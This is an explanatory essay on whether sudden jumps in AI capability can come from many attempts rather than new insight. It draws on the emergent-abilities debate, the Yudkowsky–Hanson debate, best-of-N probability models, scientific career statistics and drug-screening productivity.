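# Can dangerous jumps in AI capability come from brute-force search rather than insight?

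## What the question means, and what repeated attempts can achieve

Brute-force search makes progress by producing many attempts and keeping the best, with little understanding of why it works. Someone who forgets a bicycle lock's four-digit code and tries every number from 0000 up is using brute force. Insight is an understanding of a problem that makes good attempts much more likely or opens a new set of possible solutions. Noticing that each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit is an insight, and it cuts the maximum number of tries from ten thousand to forty.

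Most research combines brute-force search with insight. The balance matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers now give experiments to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own using tools such as a code editor, and that can make a great many attempts. If many attempts without insight can produce a capability jump (a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend), a dangerous ability could arrive before anyone understood where it would come from. The balance also matters for law. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model) above which legal duties apply. Such a threshold covers large training runs but may miss progress from many small experiments.

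An attempt is one candidate idea, program, molecule, proof or experiment that someone produces and tests. The search space is the set of solutions a search can reach, and it depends on how people state the problem. For example, a search over the settings of a petrol engine will never produce an electric motor. An evaluator is whatever scores an attempt, such as a proof checker, a benchmark, a laboratory test or a human judge. Its validity is how closely its scores track what people really want, expressed as a correlation between 0 and 1. Within a given search space, the result of a search depends on how many attempts it includes, how good they are, and how well the evaluator can tell the good ones from the bad.

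### Real jumps and artefacts of measurement

A capability can seem to jump only because of how people score it. The main dispute about this concerned language models and began with a survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On three-digit addition and similar sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP.

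In one of their cases, GPT-3 could not beat chance on a test called Word in Context even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it did beat chance. More computation turned out to be enough, without a new insight into model design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability q, and the answer has L tokens, it gets the whole answer right with probability roughly q^L. As q climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect five-token answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, and the share of perfect ten-token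 answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Scores on a benchmark that accepts only perfect answers therefore stay low for a long stretch and then rise sharply, even though the model has improved at an even pace.

Schaeffer and colleagues had good evidence that a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. When they kept the strict rule but wrote many more test questions, they found that the small models were already slightly better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

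Scoring methods may not fully explain apparent jumps in capability. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but thought this was at best part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced the pass-or-fail score on multiple-choice benchmarks with the probability the model gave to the correct choice. Performance still began to rise at a particular level of training loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point and found that their scores formed two separate clusters, again on a continuous measure.

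Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps inside small language models. They used models of several sizes, with ten random starts for each size and copies saved throughout training. On a task that requires the model to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for thousands of training steps, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At that point, several of the model's attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to draw on, had settled into the pattern the task requires. Copying those patterns into the copy saved just before the jump immediately gave it most of the ability. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

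Results on whole benchmarks point the other way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, which found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Both sets of results can hold because a benchmark averages over many small skills. If each skill appears abruptly but at a different time, the average rises gradually. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not others, which seems right.

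So a jump on a pass-or-fail score is weak evidence of a jump in the model, and one that also appears on a continuous measure is much better evidence. But a jump that appears only on the pass-or-fail score can still be dangerous. If breaking into a computer takes ten steps and all must succeed, the q^L curve describes the danger itself, including its sharp rise. Someone who uses a continuous measure, by tracking success on each step, can see that rise coming.

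### Computation, deep ideas and taste

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the training procedure shifts the model towards the better-scoring ones. Sutton, one of the field's pioneers, made the best-known case for computation over human understanding in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back on seventy years of AI research, he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin.

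Chess is the leading example. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had spent years encoding what human players know objected that brute force was no general strategy and that people do not play that way. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with a way of judging positions that the program learned by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, when computation becomes far cheaper over a slightly longer period. They therefore see human knowledge as the only way to improve a system, and building it in helps at first but later holds the system back.

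In the essay, Sutton rejects building in knowledge of the subject matter, such as chess openings or phonemes, though people often quote him as if he rejected ideas altogether. He wants researchers to build in methods that can discover such knowledge, and somebody had to invent those methods. Learning by self-play is an insight by the definition above, because it made good attempts more likely in one game after another. The rules of chess and Go also determine exactly who has won, so the evaluator is perfect and takes almost no computation to run, a shared feature that Sutton does not dwell on.

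In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had a different argument, about whether progress comes in a few large pieces or many small ones. They were debating whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world within weeks. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with Newton's calculus as the model case. To illustrate progress without insight, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, because it helps them survive, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. The special cases accumulate until they cover nearly everything the creatures meet. General addition would then bring no advantage, so evolution never finds it.

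The same essay explains how a smooth process can have a sudden result without any new idea. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago were building the first nuclear reactor from uranium and graphite. A chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. The pile reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, with only slightly less uranium, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky suggested, with some caution about the analogy, that AI systems which improve AI systems might have a similar threshold. He also expected insights to open large gaps between competing projects.

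Hanson accepted the definition of insight but disputed how large insights are. He argued that they probably follow something like a power law, with many of narrow use and a few of wide use. In a 2011 summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, he said the crux was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky argued that they are large, citing among other evidence the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are closely related. Hanson replied that humans won by accumulating knowledge through culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it and a great deal afterwards, so a large improvement in the brain's design isn't needed to explain the gap. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and observed that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run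 old methods "more vigorously". After computers mastered Go, he restated in *How Different AGI Software* that lumps exist but big ones are rare.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews some 700 pages of the debate to see whose expectations held up. It sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising and that language models have far surpassed. It sides with Hanson on computing power and on whether AI systems would converge on shared designs. Commenters contested the verdict on computing power with a thought experiment. Researchers in 2008 might have invented today's methods somewhat sooner if they had been given modern AI chips, but they might have got a long way on their existing hardware if they had been given the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. Nobody can run that experiment, and the reviewer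 concedes that much of the scoring depends on how generously one reads each side. The record supports Hanson on how much computation progress would take, but it provides less evidence about whether a few ideas were mainly responsible for putting that computation to use.

Some writers on automated research treat research output as roughly the quantity of experiments multiplied by their quality. Doubling R&D compute, the computing power a developer spends on experiments, including those that fail, doubles the number of experiments. Doubling research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, doubles the share that are useful. Taste comes from watching experiments succeed and fail, and it loses value as the field moves on. On this view, a researcher who can run too few experiments gets fewer results now and has worse judgement later. An AI system that learned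 more from each experiment than people do would improve both its results and its judgement.

### Evolution as a search without insight

Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning or understanding, which challenges the view that great advances require insight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine two arguments based on this fact in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* The first is that if a process without foresight could find a design for intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and human engineers will probably solve it by whatever method they choose. The second is that engineers could produce human-level intelligence by running an evolutionary search on computers, with enough computing power to match what natural selection did.

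Literally replaying evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on neuron counts, since most of the computation in such a search goes to testing how well each simulated brain performs. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, together they have 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals raise the total by perhaps a factor of ten. Simulating a billion years of this activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and even a century of progress at the usual rate would not have made up the difference.

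An engineer could evolve intelligence with less computation than it would take to replicate natural evolution, though. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites, and that mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good basis for choosing among these figures. That range is too wide to determine whether evolving intelligence by brute force is feasible.

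They also raise a subtler objection. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still look back and see that evolution had produced them, so the fact that humans evolved is little evidence of the odds. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily, but almost before anyone has looked at the evidence, which some find suspicious. Under the main alternatives, the argument has to rest on details of the fossil record and of how species are related. The most useful detail is that octopuses and crows became clever on separate branches from our own, which the selection effect does not guarantee. This suggests that crow-level intelligence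 is not very hard to evolve, but leaves unclear how hard it is to get from there to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still raise one's confidence that human-level AI is feasible, but by less than advocates of the evolutionary argument had supposed.

Evolution is also a poor example of pure brute force. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, but a stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. Random draws could not have found working genomes, even with one draw for every creature in history. Evolution succeeded because it kept each small improvement and built on it. That works only where a path of small improvements exists, and such a path can end before it reaches the general solution, as it did for the creatures that could add five.

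### A model of repeated attempts

Some simple probability makes these disagreements easier to compare. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1−p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1−p)^N.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance (p) of working, a hundred attempts produce at least one success about 10% of the time, a thousand do so 63% of the time, and five thousand 99%. When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of attempts, N. Doubling N therefore has almost the same effect as doubling p. This is the simplest form of the multiplicative view of taste and experiments. Brute force can substitute for skill at a fixed rate, as long as p is not zero and the evaluator recognises a success.

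Attempts usually vary in quality rather than simply succeeding or failing, so the quality of the best attempt matters most. That depends on how quality is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height fairly well, extreme results are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few attempts are far better than the rest. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of attempts better than some level x is proportional to x^(−a). If a is 2, results ten times as good are a hundred times as rare.

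| Attempts | Average best result, normal quality (standard deviations above the mean) | Average best result, Pareto quality with exponent 2 (multiples of the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 886 |

In the middle column, returns diminish quickly. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so the tallest of a hundred men stands about 18 centimetres above the average and the tallest of a million about 34, a gain of 16 centimetres from ten thousand times as many men. In the right-hand column, the best result grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts make the best result ten times as large. This growth continues until the tail ends.

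It can be hard to know which column applies, because the results of a hundred attempts may look much the same under either, even though the forecasts for a million are very different. A developer who has only run small searches therefore has little basis for predicting what a very large one will find. This is one way a search could produce a jump that nobody foresaw.

The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky can also be stated in terms of the exponent. With an exponent of 2, the best 1% of ideas account for about a tenth of the total value, and most of the rest comes from many small ideas, as Hanson expected. If the exponent is 1.1, the best 1% account for about two thirds. Both distributions are power laws, so agreeing that insights follow a power law resolves very little of the disagreement until someone measures the exponent.

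Skill can also be measured in attempts. Suppose again that quality is normally distributed, and that one team's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than ordinary. The team's best result from 100 attempts averages 3.5 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. An ordinary team needs about 2,700 attempts to match that, roughly 27 times as many. This multiple grows with the size of the search, from about 11 at 10 attempts to about 95 at 10,000. When brute force is already near its practical limit, a modest improvement in the average idea therefore helps more than almost any feasible increase in the number of attempts.

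Heavy tails also change how skill compares with repeated attempts. If skill doubles the value of every attempt, and quality follows the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, then skill has the same effect as making four times as many attempts, however many are made to begin with. A well-funded developer without that skill might simply run the extra attempts.

All of this assumes that the evaluator always picks the best attempt, but real evaluators make mistakes. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r, choosing the highest-scoring attempt gives, on average, r times the gain from a perfect evaluator. With r at 0.5, the attempt chosen from 100 is on average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Reaching the 2.5 that a perfect evaluator would achieve takes about two million attempts if r stays the same. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 improves a search of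 100 attempts as much as increasing the number of attempts more than fourfold. For a drug company whose laboratory tests poorly predict what happens in patients, a better test can help more than a bigger library of molecules.

The missing part of the gain is luck. Suppose a score consists of true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally. Then on average half of the winner's lead over the field is error, and that half disappears when the winner is tested again. This happens even when nobody cheats, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky attempts as well as good ones. The lucky part grows in absolute terms as the number of attempts increases. Scoring the finalists again on fresh data corrects for this, but it takes extra work and is easy to skip when the first score looks very good.

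### Where the model fails

Its least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. A thousand proposals from one language model, or from one group of colleagues with the same training, share habits and blind spots. If the quality of any two attempts has a correlation of 0.5, the best of a hundred attempts is about as good as the best of 16 independent ones. On pass-or-fail problems, an average success rate can hide the same limitation. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts across a set of problems may have a 2% chance on half of them and no chance on the other half, in which case it will never solve more than half the set, however many attempts it makes.

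Dependence can also help when each attempt starts from the best one so far, because the search can then go far beyond the figures in the table. If each dial on the bicycle lock reveals its own correct digit, forty tries are enough, because you can settle one dial at a time and keep the digits already found. This kind of search needs an evaluator that gives credit for partial success. It also needs attempts to come one after another, so you will usually learn less from a thousand experiments run side by side than from a thousand run in sequence.

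Evaluation errors can do more harm than the model's factor r implies, because a faulty grader may occasionally give a huge score to a worthless attempt. If such errors have a heavier tail than true quality has, they fill the top of the ranking as the search grows, and the quality of the selected attempt falls back towards the average.

The most fundamental limit is the search space. The comparisons above are between attempts drawn from a fixed set of possibilities, each with a probability p of success. Skill can raise p, and more attempts can make up for a low p. But if p is exactly zero, because the solution lies outside what the search can reach, a million attempts are no better than one. An insight that restates the problem can bring that solution within reach. No number of ordinary attempts could do the same, so the model's exchange rate between skill and attempts doesn't cover this kind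 of insight. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether p is zero or merely tiny, because both can produce a long run of failures. The experts who blamed GPT-3's design for its score on Word in Context mistook a tiny chance of success for zero.

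## Scientific careers: does the best work follow ability or output?

Scientific careers offer a way to test the best-of-N model on people. Each published paper is an attempt, its citations are its score, and databases record the output of millions of researchers. If the number of attempts matters most, the scientists who publish most should have the best papers. If ability matters more, some scientists should have much better papers than colleagues who publish just as often.

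### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, which holds that everything a creator produces has, on average, the same chance of being a hit. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), he treats discoveries as new combinations of existing ideas. Using a combination already known to work is expertise and teaches scientists little. When they don't know whether a combination works, they have to produce it and test it, and most such combinations fail, so anyone who wants more good ideas must also accept more bad ones. On this account, much of scientific creativity is a brute-force search inside one person's head.

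The rule is H = ρT + u, where H is the number of hits a person produces, T is their total number of works, ρ is the average hit rate, and u covers differences between individuals. If one paper in twenty is a hit, a scientist with 40 papers should have about two hits and a scientist with 100 should have about five. Some people can have better hit rates than others, but for the rule to hold, the rate must not rise or fall with output.

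*Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (Forthmann and Dumas, 2022) tested the formula on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon wrote correlated at 0.61 with total citations, and a line through zero, as the rule requires, predicted the data better than a more flexible one. Hit rates still varied widely. Six surgeons did clearly better than nearly all the rest, while Charles Elsberg, one of the most productive, came near the bottom. The sample is small and excludes surgeons who never became eminent.

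Comparing scientists with themselves gives better evidence. *And, not or* (Michalska-Smith and Allesina, 2017) analyzed nearly 200,000 papers by more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In years when members published more, their most-cited paper tended to do better and their least-cited paper worse, while the average stayed about the same. Randomly shuffling the citations among each member's papers reproduced this pattern almost exactly. A productive year yields a better best paper because each additional paper is another chance at a highly cited one. There was also a slight trade-off, since the top papers from productive years did a little less well than random shuffling would predict.

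Comparisons between scientists fit the equal-odds rule less well. *How Many Is Too Many?* (Larivière and Costas, 2016) measured the share of papers by 28 million researchers that were among the most-cited 1% of their field. Under that rule, the share would be the same at every level of output. Among medical and life scientists who started publishing in the early 1980s, it was generally below 1% for those with fewer than 10 papers and between 2% and 3% for those with more than 200. Among researchers who started after 2008, the share fell again at high output in every broad field except the natural sciences.

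Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016), in *Quantity and/or Quality?*, found a similar pattern among 48,000 researchers in Sweden, counting roughly the top 3.5% of papers as top papers. Life and medical scientists with 17 to 32 papers in four years had about fifty times as many top papers as those with a single paper, so top papers rose faster than output. In the social sciences they rose more slowly, and in computer science and mathematics they seemed to level off. Co-authorship complicates these results, because the head of a large laboratory can put their name on many papers that other people mostly wrote.

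The equal-odds rule therefore describes one person's good and bad years better than the differences between people. We would expect this if scientists differ in some lasting way that correlates with publishing more.

### The random-impact rule and the Q-model

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to measure that lasting difference. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and they checked the results in six other fields, from biology to economics. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years.

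They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they called the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most top papers appear in the first twenty years of a career because that is when scientists publish most. Shuffling the citations among each scientist's papers gives the same timing. The rule counts against the view that research taste grows with experience, because growing taste should make later papers more likely to be the best. Taste might still grow if something else offsets it, such as knowledge going out of date.

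The timing of a scientist's success is random, but its size depends partly on the scientist. In the Q-model, a paper's citations equal Q × p, where p is the potential of the project and Q is a personal factor that is the same for all of a scientist's projects. Potential is luck, because every scientist draws it from the same distribution. Q depends on the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so a single famous paper hardly changes it. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would explain.

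Sinatra and colleagues compared the Q-model with a model of pure luck, in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write. Both models put a scientist's best paper at a random point in their career. But the luck model gave the wrong relationship between the number of papers a scientist writes and the success of the best one, and it could not explain why scientists whose other papers do well also have better best papers. The Q-model fitted both patterns almost perfectly (R² of 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Simkin (2021) argues in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that Sinatra's team miscalculated the luck model's curve for the second pattern. In his own simulated data, the Q-model still fits better after the correction, but by much less.

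The published parameters make it possible to compare skill with output. The natural logarithm of p has a mean of 0.92 and a variance of 0.93, and the logarithm of Q has a mean of 0.93 and a variance of 0.21. Both logarithms follow a bell curve. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here is √0.93, or 0.964. A physicist with a typical Q of about 2.5 who writes 30 papers can therefore expect the best one to receive about

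exp(0.93 + 0.92 + 0.964 × 2.04) ≈ 46 citations.

The number looks low because it includes only citations from other *Physical Review* papers. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Papers written | Citations to the best paper, typical Q | Citations to the best paper, doubled Q |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46 | 91 |
| 60 | 60 | 119 |
| 100 | 71 | 143 |
| 210 | 91 | 183 |

Doubling Q doubles the citations to the best paper, while doubling the number of papers from 30 to 60 adds only about 30%. To match the gain from doubling Q, a physicist with 30 papers would need a total of about 210, and one with 100 papers would need about 950.

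Sinatra and colleagues conclude that publishing more does little for a scientist with a low Q. In their figures, going from 100 to 200 papers adds seven citations to the best paper when Q is 1.2, and more than 50 when Q is 10. But at 100 papers, the best paper has about 30 citations in the first case and 250 in the second, so doubling output raises its citations by a little over 20% in both.

With these parameters, luck (p) still accounts for 82% of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations, and Q for only 18%. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 28 kinds of creative work and found that luck's share was just over half in all of them. Among the sciences, it ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in astronomy. The 82% figure may be higher because every physicist in that sample had a career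 of at least 20 years, which probably excluded many people with a low Q.

The model also explains why equal odds fails when comparing different people. The published parameters imply a correlation of about 0.34 between the logarithms of Q and output. More productive physicists therefore tend to write better papers, even though writing an extra paper doesn't improve the others.

### Hot streaks and tenure

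A constant Q cannot fully explain scientific careers, because a scientist's good papers tend to come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) covered 20,040 scientists and several thousand artists and film directors. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as they would be by chance. The researchers explained this with a model in which the average quality of a person's work rises for a while and then drops back. About 90% of the scientists had such a streak, usually only one, and it typically lasted 3.7 years. Streaks began at random points in a career, which is why a scientist's best paper also seems to fall at random.

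Scientists did not publish more during a streak, so the improvement came from better attempts. A follow-up study, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), found that streaks tended to follow a period of exploration, in which people tried varied kinds of work, and then a period of exploitation, in which they concentrated on one. Neither phase on its own had the same link with a streak. This looks like a broad search that finds something promising, followed by attempts that build on it. An insight could produce the same pattern, since one good idea can lead to several good papers. But the evidence is a correlation, and people may settle on a topic because it has started going well.

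*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer break with the random-impact rule. The study followed 12,611 researchers at US universities for five years before and after tenure, the promotion that gives an academic a permanent job. A researcher's most-cited paper tended to come before tenure. Afterwards, a smaller share of papers reached the top 5% of their field, but more combined earlier work in unusual ways. In laboratory fields, the number of papers stayed high. Groups of researchers outside the tenure system followed the random-impact rule.

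Job security may lead people to take on riskier projects, which would change the quality of their attempts without changing the number. But selection could produce some of the same pattern, because everyone in the sample had received tenure, and a successful early paper helps a person get it. Researchers whose best work would have come later were less likely to get tenure and therefore less likely to be in the data.

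### What Q measures

Q could reflect a scientist's talent, but Sinatra and colleagues note that the model would be the same if Q reflected education, institution or other circumstances. A researcher with better equipment and stronger students would also have consistently better-cited papers.

Fame could have the same effect. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. In the simulation, authors copy most of their citations from earlier papers, favoring scientists who already have many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen only 0.2% of the time by luck alone. The simulated careers also looked much like those in the Q-model. A lasting advantage can therefore arise without any difference in talent, but the simulation cannot measure how much of the real advantage arose that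 way.

*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) extends the test beyond science to 908,417 people who contributed to software packages on the code-sharing site GitHub. It measured a contribution's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. The timing of a person's highest-impact contribution was again close to random, with a slight lean towards early work.

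Ibrahim and Zaki then asked whether a contributor's success lasts because of something permanent or because one success helps the next for a while. If the advantage is permanent, even a contributor's distant projects should be similar in impact, whereas with momentum the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. Their main analysis attributed about a fifth of the persistence to the permanent part. But dependency data were missing for more than two years, and when they excluded estimates that relied on filling the gap, the share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other, so the size of the permanent part is unsettled. They decline to call this part ability, because earlier research found that GitHub users judge code partly by its author's apparent gender and country. They detected no change in its role after the release of ChatGPT, but could have missed a moderate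 one.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific value. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin estimated from the published graphs that the physics sample contained about 25 Nobel laureates, only five of whom were among the 25 scientists with the highest Q. He calculated a correlation of 0.19 and suggested that Q might be closer to marketing ability. This understates the link between Q and Nobel prizes, since laureates made up less than 1% of the sample but 20% of the top group. Still, a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists included only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It left out Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

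The weakness of citations as a measure affects p as well as Q. Part of p is luck in who noticed a paper, so the table above probably overstates how much extra papers improve a scientist's best discovery.

Scientists also drop most bad ideas before writing them up, and databases do not record the failed experiments. Someone with a high Q might have better ideas, or might try many more and publish only the best, which would be a brute-force search that looks like skill. Career data cannot separate these two explanations, so they are better evidence about the value of publishing more papers than about the value of trying more ideas.

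Among the physicists, lasting differences between people mattered more than differences in output. A physicist one standard deviation above typical in Q could expect their best paper to receive about 58% more citations. The same step up in output, from 30 papers to 53, added about 25%. This is partly because human output varies so little. A physicist with half the Q would need seven times as many papers to compensate, and very few people can write that many. An organisation that automates its experiments, however, may be able to increase its attempts a thousandfold.

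## Drug discovery: far more candidates tested, fewer drugs per dollar

The drug industry has already multiplied its attempts on this scale. In the mid-twentieth century, chemists made candidate molecules a few at a time, and researchers tried them on animals and soon afterwards on patients. Companies automated much of this work from the 1980s. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins chemical building blocks in many combinations, let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year. Robots now routinely test millions of compounds against a single target, usually a protein thought to play a part in a disease. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find targets, became more than a billion times faster.

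Over the same decades, new drugs became far more expensive to develop. Scannell compares the industry's research spending with the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement in computer chips. Approvals per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The number of approvals did not decline, but spending per approval doubled about every nine years. Approvals are a crude measure, because a vaccine that ends a pandemic counts the same as a drug that barely improves on an old one. However, financial returns on the industry's research have also fallen since about 2000.

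### What faster screening is worth

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model to explain how testing far more candidates could yield fewer drugs per dollar. In the model, each candidate molecule has a score on a screening test, which might measure how strongly it binds to a protein or whether it helps sick mice. It also has a true quality, which is how well it would do if fully tested in patients. Both follow a bell curve across the candidates, and the correlation between them is the test's validity.

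A candidate is good if its true quality is above some threshold, and the company keeps it if its score is above a cut-off. The chance that a kept candidate is good is therefore

P(score above cut-off and quality above threshold) ÷ P(score above cut-off).

The model represents faster screening as a stricter cut-off. A company that can test a thousand molecules for each one it takes further can select just the top thousandth.

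Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, which puts the threshold for a good candidate 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the company keeps the top-scoring one in 1,000. The kept candidates score 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on average. If validity is 0.5, their true quality averages half of that, 1.68, with a spread of 0.87, and about 23% of them are good. If validity is 0.4, their true quality averages only 1.35 and about 14% are good. Testing ten times as many molecules, and keeping the top one in 10,000, raises that share to 21%. Getting back to 23% takes about twenty times the original number of molecules.

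The same equations give the chance of success for other combinations:

| Validity of the test | Keep 1 in 100 | Keep 1 in 1,000 | Keep 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 35% | 52% |

Faster screening helps little when the test is poor. At a validity of 0.2, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 3% to 6%, and so does raising validity to 0.3. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would regard a 0.1 difference in validity as noise, if they could measure it at all, but would immediately notice a tenfold gain in speed.

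Adding tests helps less than one might hope. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a validity of 0.6 and equally correlated with one another, find one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they pass are good. A second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with what happens in patients. Laboratories that validate a new test against an old one run this risk.

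Scannell and Bosley think that validity fell because the success of good tests made them unnecessary. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to effective drugs. Once the patents expired, those drugs became cheap, and there was little money in looking for better ones. Research moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the available tests are poor. These tests stay in use for decades, partly because they don't lead to cures that would make them unnecessary.

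This history is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the validity of drug tests across the decades, and measuring it precisely would mean giving large numbers of untried molecules to people. The model also accounts for far less than the hundredfold rise in cost. If validity dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 while screening became a hundred times faster, the chance of success in the table would fall from 19% to 6%, so each successful drug would need about three times as many candidates in trials.

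### Regulation and the easy targets

Stricter regulation is one possible cause of the decline. Trials that have to prove more cost more, and regulators also help decide which candidates count as good. If higher standards made good candidates ten times rarer, the 23% in the worked example would fall to about 5%, a bigger drop than losing 0.1 of validity causes. Competition also makes good candidates rarer, because a new drug must beat the cheap ones already on sale. Generic drugs accounted for about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and account for over 90% today.

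The historical effects of tighter regulation and less valid tests are also hard to separate. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried experimental drugs on patients more freely than would be acceptable now. They tested few molecules, often in badly designed experiments, but they tested them against the human disease itself. Protecting patients probably removed the industry's most valid test. Practising doctors still discover many new uses for drugs, even though they have only about a thousand approved molecules to observe.

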